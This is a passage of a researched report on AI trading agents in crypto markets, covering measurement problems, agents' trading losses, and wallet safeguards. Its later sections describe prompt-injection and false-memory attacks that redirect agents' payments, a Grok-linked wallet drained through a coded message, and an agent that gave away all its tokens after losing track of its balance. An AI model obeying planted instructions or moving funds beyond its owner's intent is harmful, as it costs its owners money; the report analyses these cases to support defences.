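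Even the number of registered identities is uncertain. Xiong and colleagues found 50,985 on Base and 32,343 on Ethereum in May. Jin and colleagues report only 40,591 and 29,172 in August, although new registrations should have raised the totals. Xiong and colleagues read the registry's records directly, while Jin and colleagues used a public data service that probably leaves out some identities.

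### Transaction patterns

Transaction patterns distinguish software from people more reliably than they distinguish one kind of software from another. A program almost certainly controlled the three wallets on Base that sold ETH roughly every two minutes, but such a regular schedule suggests a simple script more than a language model.

*Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale* (Korolev, 2026) describes a system that scores addresses by their place in a network of transactions on five blockchains. It uses 25 features, including how often an address transacts and how many other addresses it deals with. One of its two scores estimates whether an address is an "AI agent".

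The system learned this category from labelled examples, and Korolev checked the 10,007 examples in the Ethereum test data. The largest groups included MEV bots, DEX routers (programs that pass swaps on to pools), vault strategies that move deposits by set rules, and operators of services secured by staked ETH. These fit Korolev's broad definition of an autonomous economic agent, but a sandwich bot doesn't need a language model, and a router only carries out swaps that others request.

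The system finds 79% of the labelled examples (about 7,900) at a threshold that flags 0.1% of Ethereum addresses (about 323,000). Korolev's data don't show how many of the other roughly 315,000 flagged addresses are automated, let alone how many use a language model.

### Proof of which program ran

Hardware can provide stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement identifying the code inside it. If the TEE also creates the wallet's key and never releases it, every transaction from that wallet must come from that code. Anyone relying on this proof still has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

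Another method is zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML), in which the operator produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model gave a particular output for a particular input. Others can check the proof without running the model. For this to identify a trading agent, the operator would also have to prove that the output determined the trade.

Neither method rules out that a person chose the trade. Someone could type "buy 5 ETH now" into the prompt, and the proof of how the model ran would still be correct.

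ERC-8004's Validation Registry could publish both kinds of proof, along with checks by validators who rerun an agent's work and lose a deposit if they misreport the result. However, Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of that registry on any of the three blockchains by May 2026.

### Do agents drive 19% of on-chain activity?

The claim that AI agents account for more than 19% of on-chain activity comes from DWF Labs' *Will Agents take over DeFi?* (2026), published by the crypto investor DWF Ventures on 16 April. The report's summary attributes 19% to "agentic activity", but its main text gives that figure for "automated and agentic activity" combined, which would include every MEV bot. The report cites only unnamed "reports" and doesn't say whether the percentage is of wallets, transactions or money.

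CryptoSlate's *Staggering $28 trillion flows through crypto’s ‘agent economy’* repeated the figure as a share of transactions but warned readers not to treat it as a clean measure of autonomous finance.

The number probably came from the analytics company DappRadar. In *In-depth Exploration of AI Agents*, Gherghelas (2025) reported for DappRadar that AI apps had reached 19% "dominance" in June 2025, just behind games at 20%, with 4.5 million wallets using them each day. Digital Watch's *AI crypto apps see explosive user growth in 2025* (2025) described the same 19% as market share. Gherghelas also counted 17,124 agents launched on Virtuals, a platform for creating them, and DWF Labs reports "over 17,000". DWF Labs doesn't name DappRadar, but two matching figures are unlikely to be a coincidence.

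If DappRadar is the source, the 19% is the share of active wallets that used apps in the AI category, and the figure was ten months old when DWF Labs published it. It would include the wallet of a person who opened an AI-themed game. Gherghelas noted that not all of these apps used agents.

DWF Labs' other figures also make it hard to read the 19% as a share of money. The report estimates that bots generate over 76% of stablecoin transfer volume, so all automated activity can be 19% of the total only if the two percentages measure different things. It also estimates that agents directly hold just over $39 million in deposits, excluding money that reaches them through vaults. That is about 0.01% of the $320 billion in stablecoins that CryptoSlate reports.

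Activity on x402, a standard that lets software pay for online services, looks much larger when measured by number of payments than by value. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, or about 5.5 cents each. A simple script can make these payments too, so even this count isn't limited to AI agents.

### Biases in measuring agents' returns

To measure how well agents trade, a researcher needs a list of their wallets. If the list includes only agents that still work, it leaves out those that lost their money and shut down. Suppose 100 agents start with $1,000 each, 60 lose everything and the other 40 gain 20%. The survivors gained 20% on average, but the whole group lost 52% of its money. The registry doesn't solve this problem, because an agent whose registration file has gone offline can look the same as one that never worked.

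Operators with many wallets create a different bias. On Ethereum, 1% of owners hold 58.5% of the registered identities. If an operator runs 64 wallets that trade at random, each with a 50% chance of profit in any month, about two will be profitable five months in a row. The operator can advertise those two and ignore the rest. Even if a researcher finds all 64, the wallets may all run the same strategy, and counting them as independent results would make the average look far more certain than it is.

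One way to identify wallets run by the same operator is to group them by the address that first sent them money. Xiong and colleagues did this to find linked accounts among those submitting ratings. But this method can wrongly link strangers who withdrew from the same exchange, and it misses an operator who funds each wallet from a different source.

Agents with public wallets are also unlikely to be typical. A trader with a profitable strategy has good reason to hide it, since others could copy it or trade ahead of it. A trader with poor results may also prefer privacy, so the bias could go in either direction. Three of the four projects with public wallets in Yu and colleagues' sample had their own token to promote, and the fourth, Alpha Arena, was a public contest between AI models.

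## How have AI trading agents performed?

Most AI trading agents with public records have lost money. But some traded in simulated accounts and others in markets built for an experiment. The largest reported losses were to people who bought tokens named after agents.

### Agents with their own tokens

Yu and colleagues found that only three of the ten projects they selected were actively trading pooled money. They also measured returns at 11 projects on Solana. Each of these 11 had a treasury, the pool of money that the agent or its team invests, and a token that anyone could buy. The token's price depended on what other buyers would pay, and no reliable mechanism passed the treasury's gains on to holders.

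By the end of February 2026, the 11 treasuries had a combined net gain of $34.3 million, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens had a combined net loss of $191.7 million. A treasury's results were often largely unrelated to those of its token holders. Eliza's treasury gained substantially while its token holders lost slightly, and Truth Terminal's treasury lost money while its holders gained. Axelrod, a project on Base, had a token worth $22.7 million at its peak, but its treasury never held more than $2,244.

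The $191.7 million is therefore a loss from speculation in tokens, and most of it comes from one project. The 9,982 holders of Aiccelerate DAO's token lost an average of $16,614 each, or about $166 million in total. One of those wallets lost $56.7 million, a fifth of what all the tokens were worth at their peak. An ordinary speculator is unlikely to have held so many. Yu and colleagues infer trades from daily changes in each wallet's balance, which means they count tokens received for free as purchases at that day's price, so a founder who paid nothing could appear to have lost a huge amount.

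The median holder lost between $0 and $29.69, depending on the project, and $3.93 for Eliza. The top 1% of profitable wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. This implies that winners gained about $2.2 billion and losers lost about $2.4 billion, so most of the money moved from some holders to others.

Yu and colleagues give two figures for holders' combined gains at the peak, $3.85 billion and just over $2.4 billion. The gains of Eliza's holders alone reached $2.45 billion, so the lower figure may cover only that project. These were mostly paper gains that holders could not all have cashed in, because mass selling would have pushed the price down. The tokens later fell by an average of 93% from their peaks, while the largest fall in SOL during the study was 54%.

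The treasuries' gain is also uncertain. Eliza's treasury fell from a peak of $23.0 million to about $139,000 in November 2025, so it can no longer hold much of its profit. The method counts any token that leaves the wallet as a sale, even if the team only moved it elsewhere.

Two of the three authors work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and the third works at Ava Labs, which develops the Avalanche blockchain. They attribute the losses to an immature market rather than a flaw in the idea of agent platforms, a conclusion that suits investors in the sector.

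### 3,505 agents in a closed market

DX Terminal Pro gives a clearer view of agents' own trading. From 26 February to 18 March 2026, 3,505 users deposited real ETH in vaults, programs that held the money while an AI agent traded it. Users wrote instructions and adjusted five sliders for settings such as risk and trade size, but they couldn't choose trades themselves. Every agent used the same Qwen model, according to *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026). About every five minutes, each agent had to choose whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The agents could trade only 12 joke tokens, which the organisers had launched for the event in Uniswap pools on Base.

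These rules made it hard to profit. Each swap cost 2.3%, so an agent that bought a token and sold it at the same price lost about 4.5%. The organisers also periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and used the ETH in its pool to buy the leading token. Holders of the eliminated token received some compensation.

The group's later paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), reports that the median vault returned 0.492 times its stake and that 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Yet together, owners withdrew 92% of the ETH they had deposited (4,589 of 4,984).

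The median return can differ from the total return because it gives small vaults the same weight as large ones. For example, if nine owners each deposit 1 ETH and lose half of it, and a tenth deposits 47 ETH and gets it all back, the median owner recovers 50% of their deposit, but the owners together recover 92%.

Barton and colleagues don't break down returns by deposit size, so it isn't clear whether large vaults did better. Two features of the event probably contributed to the gap. Owners could withdraw ETH that their agents had never spent, which raised the total. The agents also traded against one another through the pools, so much of what one vault lost on a token went to vaults that had sold it earlier at a higher price.

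Fees explain part of the overall loss, possibly about half. A 2.3% fee on about $20 million of trades comes to $460,000, and the missing 395 ETH was worth roughly $900,000 at the price implied by Arbitrum's seizure of stolen ETH a month later. To lose half its stake to fees alone, however, a vault would have had to swap its whole balance about 30 times. Vaults averaged 86 transactions, but many were for only a small part of the balance, so falling token prices probably caused more of the median vault's loss.

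Falling prices hurt many vaults at once because the agents tended to buy the same tokens. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the token FEET within one hour, peaking at 441 purchases in a minute. The agents couldn't communicate, but they all saw the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume and price that the next agent saw. Of 908 vaults that bought on launch day, only 82 still held the token when Barton and colleagues measured the results. About 89% of those were at a loss, and the average return was −20.1%.

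Agents sold in waves too. In the largest wave, they sold a token called POOPCOIN 438 times, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. The average overlap between two vaults' holdings also rose from 0.30 to 0.47, on a scale where 0 means they have no tokens in common and 1 means they hold the same set.

However, the agents didn't always trade in the same direction. About 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same token. The same model could take both sides because its users had chosen different settings and its vaults held different tokens.

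No people traded in this market, so the experiment can't show whether human traders would have done better under the same rules.

### Leveraged trading on Hyperliquid

The same laboratory, DX Research Group, later let users create agents to trade on Hyperliquid, an exchange with its own blockchain. These agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. Traders can take positions larger than the money they put up, and the ratio is called leverage. At a leverage of 5, a 20% price move against the trader would wipe out that money. The exchange liquidates (forcibly closes) the position shortly before that happens.

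Barton and colleagues followed the agents from 8 June to 15 August 2026. Between 91 and 117 were active at a time, and most traded at live prices with a simulated account that started with $10,000. The simulation charged fees but assumed no slippage. It also left out funding (the regular payments between the two sides of a perpetual contract) and liquidated positions later than Hyperliquid would have. The agents would probably have done worse with real money.

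Barton and colleagues compared the agents with Hyperliquid accounts holding between $1,000 and $100,000. The results for trades cover four days in August, and the results for accounts cover a week:

| Measure | AI agents | Retail accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Trades that made a profit | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per trade | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Median time a position stayed open | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
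| Accounts that made a profit | 15% | 53% |
| New positions that bet on a rising price | about 78% | about 60% |

The gap between the agents' 41% of profitable trades and the retail accounts' 50% is uncertain. The agents' figure comes from only 353 trades, and trades made on the same day tend to win or lose together. Barton and colleagues estimate that ignoring this makes margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. The corrected margin for the agents is roughly 13 percentage points either way, so their range includes 50%. The retail accounts also come from Hyperliquid's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders, and some of them may be bots.

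The evidence on the size of the agents' bets is much stronger, because it covers 6,400 closed positions over nearly seven weeks. Barton and colleagues sorted these into six equal groups by how volatile the asset had been over the previous day. The calmest and most volatile groups compare as follows:

| | Calmest sixth | Most volatile sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hourly price movement | 0.31% | 1.75% |
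| Median leverage | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Median size of position | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Positions liquidated | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median return | −0.11% | −0.98% |

Median leverage was also 5.0 in the four groups between them. The agents took slightly larger positions in the more volatile assets. A cautious trader would use less leverage when prices moved more, so that a typical bad day cost about the same. Only 205 positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades.

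Barton and colleagues also say that the agents failed to keep their gains. They report that 43.2% of positions could have been at least 3% ahead at some point within 24 hours, yet 49.3% of those closed at a loss. This is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it sounds. If prices moved at random, with the volatility reported for each group, about 42% of positions would reach a 3% gain within 24 hours, so getting that far ahead took no skill. The similarity of the two figures also suggests that the measure covers the full 24 hours, although agents typically closed positions after about two. Some of the gains may therefore have appeared only after the agents had sold.

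### Alpha Arena

The start-up Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, the best-known contest between AI traders. In its first season, which began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days, six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade on Hyperliquid. The models worked from numerical data without human intervention, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. They could trade six cryptocurrencies and made a decision every three minutes, according to Ross's *Zero alpha*. The maximum leverage was 20x.

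All reports agree that only two models made money, but they disagree about the losers. The table compares Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) with the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*:

| Model | Return according to Sina | Return according to ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
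| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | −42.0% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | −57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | −45.6% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | −58.7% |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that GPT-5 lost 63%, in line with Sina's figure. The six models together lost between 28% and 30% of their money by either set of figures.

The gap in returns between Qwen, which traded 43 times, and Gemini, which traded 238 times, could reflect overtrading or luck. Each model had only one account for 17 days, and high leverage can turn a few lucky or unlucky trades into a large gap.

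The next season, called 1.5, shows how unstable the rankings were. From 20 November to early December 2025, eight models traded tokens that followed the prices of US technology stocks. Each model received $10,000 for each of four contests, making $320,000 across all eight. One contest encouraged defensive trading, and another allowed high leverage. The models lost about a third of the total, and only six of the 32 results were profitable.

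Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% in the contest where models could see how their rivals were doing and 12.1% across all four contests. It made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen, the previous winner, made 1,418. Sina reports that a second full season, with longer trials and models that Nof1 trained itself, had not begun by late November 2026.

The median result in a trading contest is more informative than the winner's, which may just be luck. A Bloomberg story republished by ThinkAdvisor cites the blog Flat Circle's comparison of 11 contests between AI models. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

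Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that language models can't make money by themselves and need "a very sophisticated harness", meaning the software around the model. Nof1, which raised $15 million in May 2026, is building a product to help retail traders create agents. DX Research Group also builds harnesses, and it concludes that they matter more than the choice of model. Both companies have a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but neither gains by reporting that its agents lost money, so their poor results are more convincing than the diagnosis.

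### Contests between agents and people

Agents lost less than people in a trading contest held by Aster, a crypto exchange. ForkLog's *Human Team Defeated by AI in Aster Trading Tournament* reports that 70 people and 30 specially trained agents received $10,000 each. The people lost 32.21% as a group and the agents lost 4.48%.

The prize rules probably explain much of the difference. Aster covered all losses and let participants keep their profits, according to ForkLog, so human traders had an incentive to gamble. Under these rules, someone who bets the whole $10,000 on a coin toss either wins $10,000 or loses nothing. The person who won the contest made $13,650, while the best agent finished eighth. The contest rewarded large profits and did not penalise risk, but Aster (2026) presented the result as evidence of AI's "superior risk control".

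Elm Wealth (2026) tested price prediction separately from bet sizing in a non-crypto trading game. Five expert traders predicted market direction about as well as Claude and ChatGPT, and most of the experts also sized their bets sensibly. An agent that predicts as well as an expert can still lose badly if it takes too much leverage, as the Hyperliquid agents did.

### Newer models and simpler tasks

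The Alpha Arena models are now old, but tests from 2026 don't show that newer ones have solved the problem. *LiveMACE* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, simulated money to trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 US stocks for about 30 days from 13 April. It scored four abilities separately from returns, and a different model led on each. GPT-5.4 was best at using tools and Gemini at following rules.

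*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark from November, concludes that the agents earn the return that comes from the whole market rising (beta) but no additional return from skill (alpha). For example, an agent that holds ETH while ETH rises 20% has a good return but no alpha.

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports that Qwen earned the largest profit of the agents tested in foreign exchange, a larger and more heavily regulated market than crypto. Barton and colleagues replayed recorded trading decisions with Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen models and found no measurable difference in decision quality, but a replay can't show what an agent would earn.

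Public tests may also miss the best agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that none of the AI trading bots he follows has shown a lasting advantage. He expects that when such strategies start to work, their owners will keep quiet.

Agents may do better at narrower jobs. Moving stablecoins such as USDC between lending platforms mainly requires comparing interest rates and risks, not predicting prices. Giza's 30,000 agents, which do this kind of work, managed $6.9 million in November 2025, or about $230 each. An extra percentage point of interest on that average balance would earn about $2.30 a year, before gas and fees.

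Older software already moves deposits between lending platforms without a language model. *DeFi Yield Aggregators* (2026) examined one such service, Yearn, which uses Aave, Compound, Sky and Morpho. Yearn's USDC vault earned a steady 5.41% a year, with 86.9% of the money deployed. To improve on Yearn, an AI agent would have to beat that rate after costs without taking more risk. No independent study seems to have tested whether Giza's agents do.

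### Fees, bad choices, bad sizing or adversaries?

Only the Hyperliquid agents' records allow even a rough split of the losses between fees and the trades themselves. Between 8 June and 26 July 2026, those agents lost $217,000, including fees of 5.5 basis points on each purchase or sale. Without fees, they would have lost $148,000 on the same trades, so fees account for about a third of the loss.

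Poor choices of what to trade seem to have cost less. Prices moved by an average of 1.4% in the four hours before the agents joined in, then 0.07% against them over the next four, though the margin of error on the second figure includes zero. Barton and colleagues tested many sources of information and found none that helped the agents predict direction, so the agents' choices were close to random. Random choices alone would lose little before fees, so most of the remaining loss probably came from bad sizing, which led to the liquidations.

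Alpha Arena's public results don't separate these causes, but its busiest traders must have paid a lot in fees. If each of Qwen's 1,418 trades was a single $1,000 order at 5.5 basis points, its fees would come to $780, or nearly 8% of its stake. On the same assumptions, Grok's 158 trades would have cost $87 in fees.

Adversaries had little chance to exploit any of these agents. Simulated orders on Hyperliquid never reached another trader. In DX Terminal Pro, the organisers' software allowed only the 12 approved tokens and limited trade size and slippage. The pools were also on Base, where pending transactions are not public. Alpha Arena's models placed real orders, but through an order book and in major cryptocurrencies, where a $10,000 account has little effect on the price.

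The token projects' treasuries were much more exposed. Most of their holdings were in tokens with a total market value below $10 million, and the 11 that Yu and colleagues measured traded on Solana, where sandwich bots have made the most money. Anyone could also watch the treasuries' public addresses and try to trade ahead of them. But Yu and colleagues valued each day's trades at that day's median price, so their figures don't show whether bots sandwiched any of the purchases.

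## What losses are peculiar to AI agents?

An AI agent can lose track of what it owns after a software crash, or treat a stranger's message as an order from its owner. Anyone who can run the same model may also be able to predict the agent's trades. Paying too much in fees and taking on too much leverage are mistakes that people make too.

### How Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens

On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, announced that he had given an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a Solana wallet with $50,000 in it. Strangers launched a token named after the agent, LOBSTAR, and sent the agent 5% of the supply. When people on X begged it for money, the agent would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and send it to them with a mocking comment.

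On 22 February, a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent 52.4 million LOBSTAR, its entire holding.

Writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash traced the mistake to a crash:

1. The agent's conversation contained a tool name longer than 200 characters, and the model's provider rejected every further request.
2. Pash started a new session. Files describing the agent's personality and tools survived, but the record of its token balance existed only in the old conversation. The software normally saves important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but the crash bypassed that step.
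3. The agent read its old chat logs and picked up the habit of buying tokens for beggars. It did not pick up the fact that it already owned 5% of the supply.
4. It bought about $300 of LOBSTAR, checked its balance only afterwards, and took all 52 million tokens to be the new purchase.

HodlFM (2026) reported an X user's alternative explanation, that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens and got the decimal places wrong. Pash's account explains why the agent sent everything it had, which would be a coincidence if the X user were right.

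Reports of the loss range from the agent's own figure of $250,000 to Pash's of roughly $450,000. HodlFM puts it at about $441,000 at the time of the transfer. All three are paper values, which multiply the number of tokens by a recent price, and DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* describes the $250,000 as a value "on paper". The highest works out to 0.86 cents per token and the lowest to 0.48 cents. The price moved between roughly 0.4 and 1.1 cents around that time, so all three could have been right at different moments.

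The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, or 0.08 cents per token, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. A seller in a hurry could not have got any of the amounts above. The $40,000 is therefore the better estimate of what the agent gave away, although a patient seller might have got more.

Pash may even have profited overall. The publicity increased trading in LOBSTAR, and that trading paid fees to the agent's wallet, which held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. Some traders suspected a stunt, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

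A fixed script would have sent a preset amount, and a person would probably have remembered owning 5% of all the tokens. The agent could reconstruct its habits from text but not the state of its wallet. A $500 limit per transfer would have prevented the loss, even with the same model.

### Manipulated instructions and false memories

A language model receives its owner's instructions, web pages and records of earlier conversations as text, and has no reliable way to separate the instructions it should follow from the rest. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a social media reply or an invoice. In a memory injection, the attacker plants a false record in the agent's stored history. The record may have no effect until the owner asks for a payment. It then causes the agent to send the money to the wrong address.

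*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested two attacks on ElizaOS, the framework behind Eliza. In the first, a reply on X made the test agent send a small amount of real ETH to a stranger. Marking outside text as untrusted stopped that attack. In the second, however, a false memory planted through Discord later redirected a payment requested on X, because the agent used the same memory on both platforms.

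A controlled study then tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 on 135 multi-step crypto tasks. Prompt injections almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time on the strongest model. Warnings in the agent's instructions helped much less against false memories than against injected prompts. An agent needs its own history to complete its tasks, so it can't disregard that history as easily as a stranger's post.

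Training worked better than warnings. Patlan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples that included false memories, and the attacks' success rate on simpler tasks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, or from about 103 of 121 attacks to two. The trained model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks. But the training examples resembled the test attacks, so a new kind of false memory might work more often. The study placed the false memories directly in the model's input, so its success rates don't account for the difficulty of planting them.

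Newer models resist many injected prompts. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model ten wallet tasks each, six of them with planted instructions. Both models ignored a fake invoice and a fake exchange pool, but both proposed depositing ETH in a fake bridge, a service that supposedly moves tokens to another blockchain, because the request looked just like a legitimate one. Haiku tried to follow two other planted instructions, but a safety filter stopped it. Ghosh had told the models they were in a test environment, which may have made them more careful.

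### Documented thefts

In May 2026, an attacker took 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, the AI model made by xAI. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. The trading platform Bankr had created the wallet automatically and accepted commands from Grok's account on X. The attacker used a coded message on X to get the two AI systems to authorise the transfer.

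The wallet's permissions made this possible. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first gave the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer tools, so an outsider could remove a restriction meant to protect it. Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI administered the wallet. Bankr later reported that about 80% of the money had been returned.

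An earlier theft is less clearly a failure of the model. In March 2025, an attacker broke into the control panel of the AIXBT agent and used it to make the agent send ETH worth $106,200, according to HodlFM. Marino and Juels list this as a command injection attack, but an agent is supposed to follow commands from its control panel, and a thief with similar access to an ordinary trading bot could have emptied its wallet too.

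Bankr also confirmed that an attacker had accessed 14 of its users' wallets. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that Bankr told victims to create new keys on clean devices and check for malware. That advice suggests the attacker was more likely to have stolen keys than to have manipulated the model.

The widely repeated figure of $45 million for AI agents' losses in 2026 is unproven. The Lobstar Wilde and Grok cases total at most about $650,000, even at paper value, and a larger figure could easily include ordinary thefts from companies that sell AI products.

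### The CoinAlg bind

An adversary may be able to profit from an agent by predicting its trades, without controlling it. *The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026) studies this risk in collective investment algorithms, or CoinAlgs, which make trades for many investors using shared logic. It argues that a CoinAlg can't guarantee fairness to its investors without losing profit to arbitrageurs.

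Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts that ETH will rise from 2,000 to 2,100 USDC. Ignoring fees, it can buy 24.1 ETH from the example pool, which raises the pool's price to 2,100, and later make a profit of 1,220 USDC. If a copycat knows the plan and buys first until the pool's price reaches 2,050, the copycat makes 922 USDC and leaves the algorithm only 298. The copycat gets three quarters of the profit by buying during the first half of the price rise, because the pool sells its cheapest ETH first.

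Keeping the algorithm secret prevents outsiders from doing this, but not insiders. Fábrega and colleagues call a CoinAlg economically fair if an insider who knows its trades in advance can't extract appreciably more than an outsider could. They measure its privacy by the distance between the trades the public would expect and the trades it is likely to make. An unfair algorithm must be at least partly private, because an insider can earn more than any outsider only by knowing something the public doesn't. A private algorithm can still be fair if its secrets have no trading value.

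Publishing the algorithm removes the insider's advantage but lets everyone predict its trades. The algorithm could still prevent a sandwich attack on a single trade by refusing to pay more than the current price. But when it trades repeatedly, an attacker can threaten to block every order by pushing the price past that limit each time.

Fábrega and colleagues model this as bargaining over a surplus s. The algorithm offers the attacker an amount e. If the attacker accepts, the algorithm's profit is proportional to s − e. If the attacker blocks the trade, the algorithm gets nothing and the attacker pays a cost proportional to √e. In any one round, the attacker would therefore do better to accept even a tiny offer, so the threat to block works only if the attacker commits to it in advance, for example through a smart contract. They prove that the attacker can then demand a share greater than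 zero in every round, but not how large that share is.

Simulations give a better idea of the size of these losses. Fábrega and colleagues tested an algorithm with perfect knowledge of future prices in two Uniswap v3 pools, using data from June 2024 to July 2025. In one example with 300 ETH, sandwich attacks reduced its profit by 27.6%, and a copycat took nearly all of it. Even an attacker who learned only whether the next trade was a buy or a sell cut the profit by 17.8%.

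No real agent predicts prices perfectly, and a copycat can't expect to profit from a bad forecast. The Hyperliquid agents' choices were close to random, so copying them would have gained little. A sandwich attacker only needs to know that a large enough order is coming, so the quality of the agent's forecast doesn't matter.

### Public wallets and shared models

An adversary can see from a public wallet what an agent owns, which tokens it prefers and how often it trades. If the adversary also knows which model the agent uses, it can give that model the same market data and see what it chooses, without understanding how the model works. A private connection offers little protection against this, because the adversary can predict the trade without seeing the transaction.

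The adversary must still guess the agent's instructions and settings fairly accurately. The agents in DX Terminal Pro often rushed to buy the same token, but different settings could put them on opposite sides of a trade. A group of such agents may therefore be easier to predict than any one of them.

Random timing makes an algorithm's trades harder to predict. In one simulation by Fábrega and colleagues, the algorithm traded at secret, random times, about twice a day. The attacker had to buy early and risk a price change while waiting, but still made a profit on average.

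Nobody seems to have measured how much adversaries earn by predicting AI agents. Fábrega and colleagues say that truly transparent CoinAlgs don't exist yet, and all seven AI investment projects they list keep their algorithms private. Yu and colleagues warn that public agent wallets are exposed to front-running, but they can't measure this with their daily data. The closest measured case is the bot that made $206 from three wallets on Base that probably didn't belong to AI agents.

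### Spending limits and approved recipients

In the riskiest arrangement, the agent has the wallet's private key and can sign any transaction. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) associates this with early trading scripts and describes two safer levels. At the first, the wallet is a smart contract that enforces spending limits and accepts only approved programs and functions. The agent can use a session key, which works only within those rules. At the second level, separate software also simulates and checks every transaction before it is signed.

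*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) adds time limits, approved recipients, emergency revocation and human approval for transactions above a set amount. It recommends enforcing firm limits as close to the wallet as possible and leaving questions of judgement, such as whether a recipient is appropriate, to software outside the blockchain.

Each limit stops only some mistakes. A list of approved recipients would block many redirected payments, but Lobstar Wilde's purpose included paying strangers, so it needed a spending cap instead. The Grok theft shows that limits also fail when outsiders can lift them.

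The best available evidence on these controls comes from a test by Ghosh, who ran 140 harmful and 120 honest scenarios on a simulated blockchain:

| Protection | Harmful scenarios prevented | Honest scenarios allowed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Approved programs and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy check before signing | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
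| The same checks, plus limits enforced during the transaction | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

The simulation missed every attack in which something changed between the check and the trade. For example, a token's owner could raise its transfer fee after the simulation had shown a fair result. Ghosh's system, in the last row, calculates the minimum balance the wallet should have after the trade and cancels the whole transaction if the result is lower. This typically uses about 41,000 extra units of gas, roughly twice as much as a simple transfer.

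Having a second AI model review transactions was a weaker safeguard. Claude Opus 5.5 prevented 58.3% of the attacks in a subset of the scenarios. Showing it the simulation helped it recognise a fake pool but made it more likely to approve a pool whose owner later replaced the code. It approved such a pool in two of five cases without the simulation and in all five with it.

Nine of the ten slow drains got past Ghosh's system. In these attacks, the agent made 20 to 30 swaps that each lost about 1.8%, below the limit of 3% per transaction. A loss budget of $5,000 per session kept each attacker's gain below $4,800, compared with up to $10,800 without protection. But the budget also counts ordinary trading costs as losses, and in a separate test it blocked 9 of 200 legitimate transactions. An attacker could also start again in the next session.

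Ghosh designed both the system and the attacks, and warns that the percentages don't predict how well the system would work in real use. There don't seem to be comparable figures for agent wallets holding real money.

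## How quickly do traders and agents adapt, and where does the adaptation happen?

Mancino and Rezzoli followed 36,205 Ethereum addresses between November 2024 and February 2025 and found that 37.2% of victims sent their first private transaction within 60 days of a first sandwich attack. The share rose with each further attack and passed 54% by the seventh. They report that 7.5% sent nothing from the same address in the 60 days after a first attack, although their own counts imply 5.8%. That share fell to between 1% and 2% after repeated attacks.

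### Did the attacks cause the switch?

Mancino and Rezzoli call the rise from 37% to 54% a learning effect, but private routing was spreading anyway, from 34.8% of all Ethereum transactions in January 2025 to 50.1% in February. A jump that large in one month looks more like a few popular wallets or apps changing their settings than many thousands of people learning separately. Users of those wallets would count as having adapted without knowing it.

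Addresses that suffered more attacks in the study sent more transactions overall, so they also had more chances to use a private route. If each transaction had a 5% chance of going through privately, for reasons unrelated to attacks, a trader who sent 10 transactions in 60 days would have a 40% chance of using a private route at least once, and one who sent 15 would have a 54% chance. These percentages are close to the real ones, even though the traders in this example don't learn from attacks.

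Switchers and non-switchers had lost almost the same amounts, which suggests that larger losses didn't lead people to switch. In random pairs of one switcher and one non-switcher, the person from a given group would have lost more about 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Many victims traded again the same day, which Mancino and Rezzoli take as a sign that most hadn't noticed the attack.

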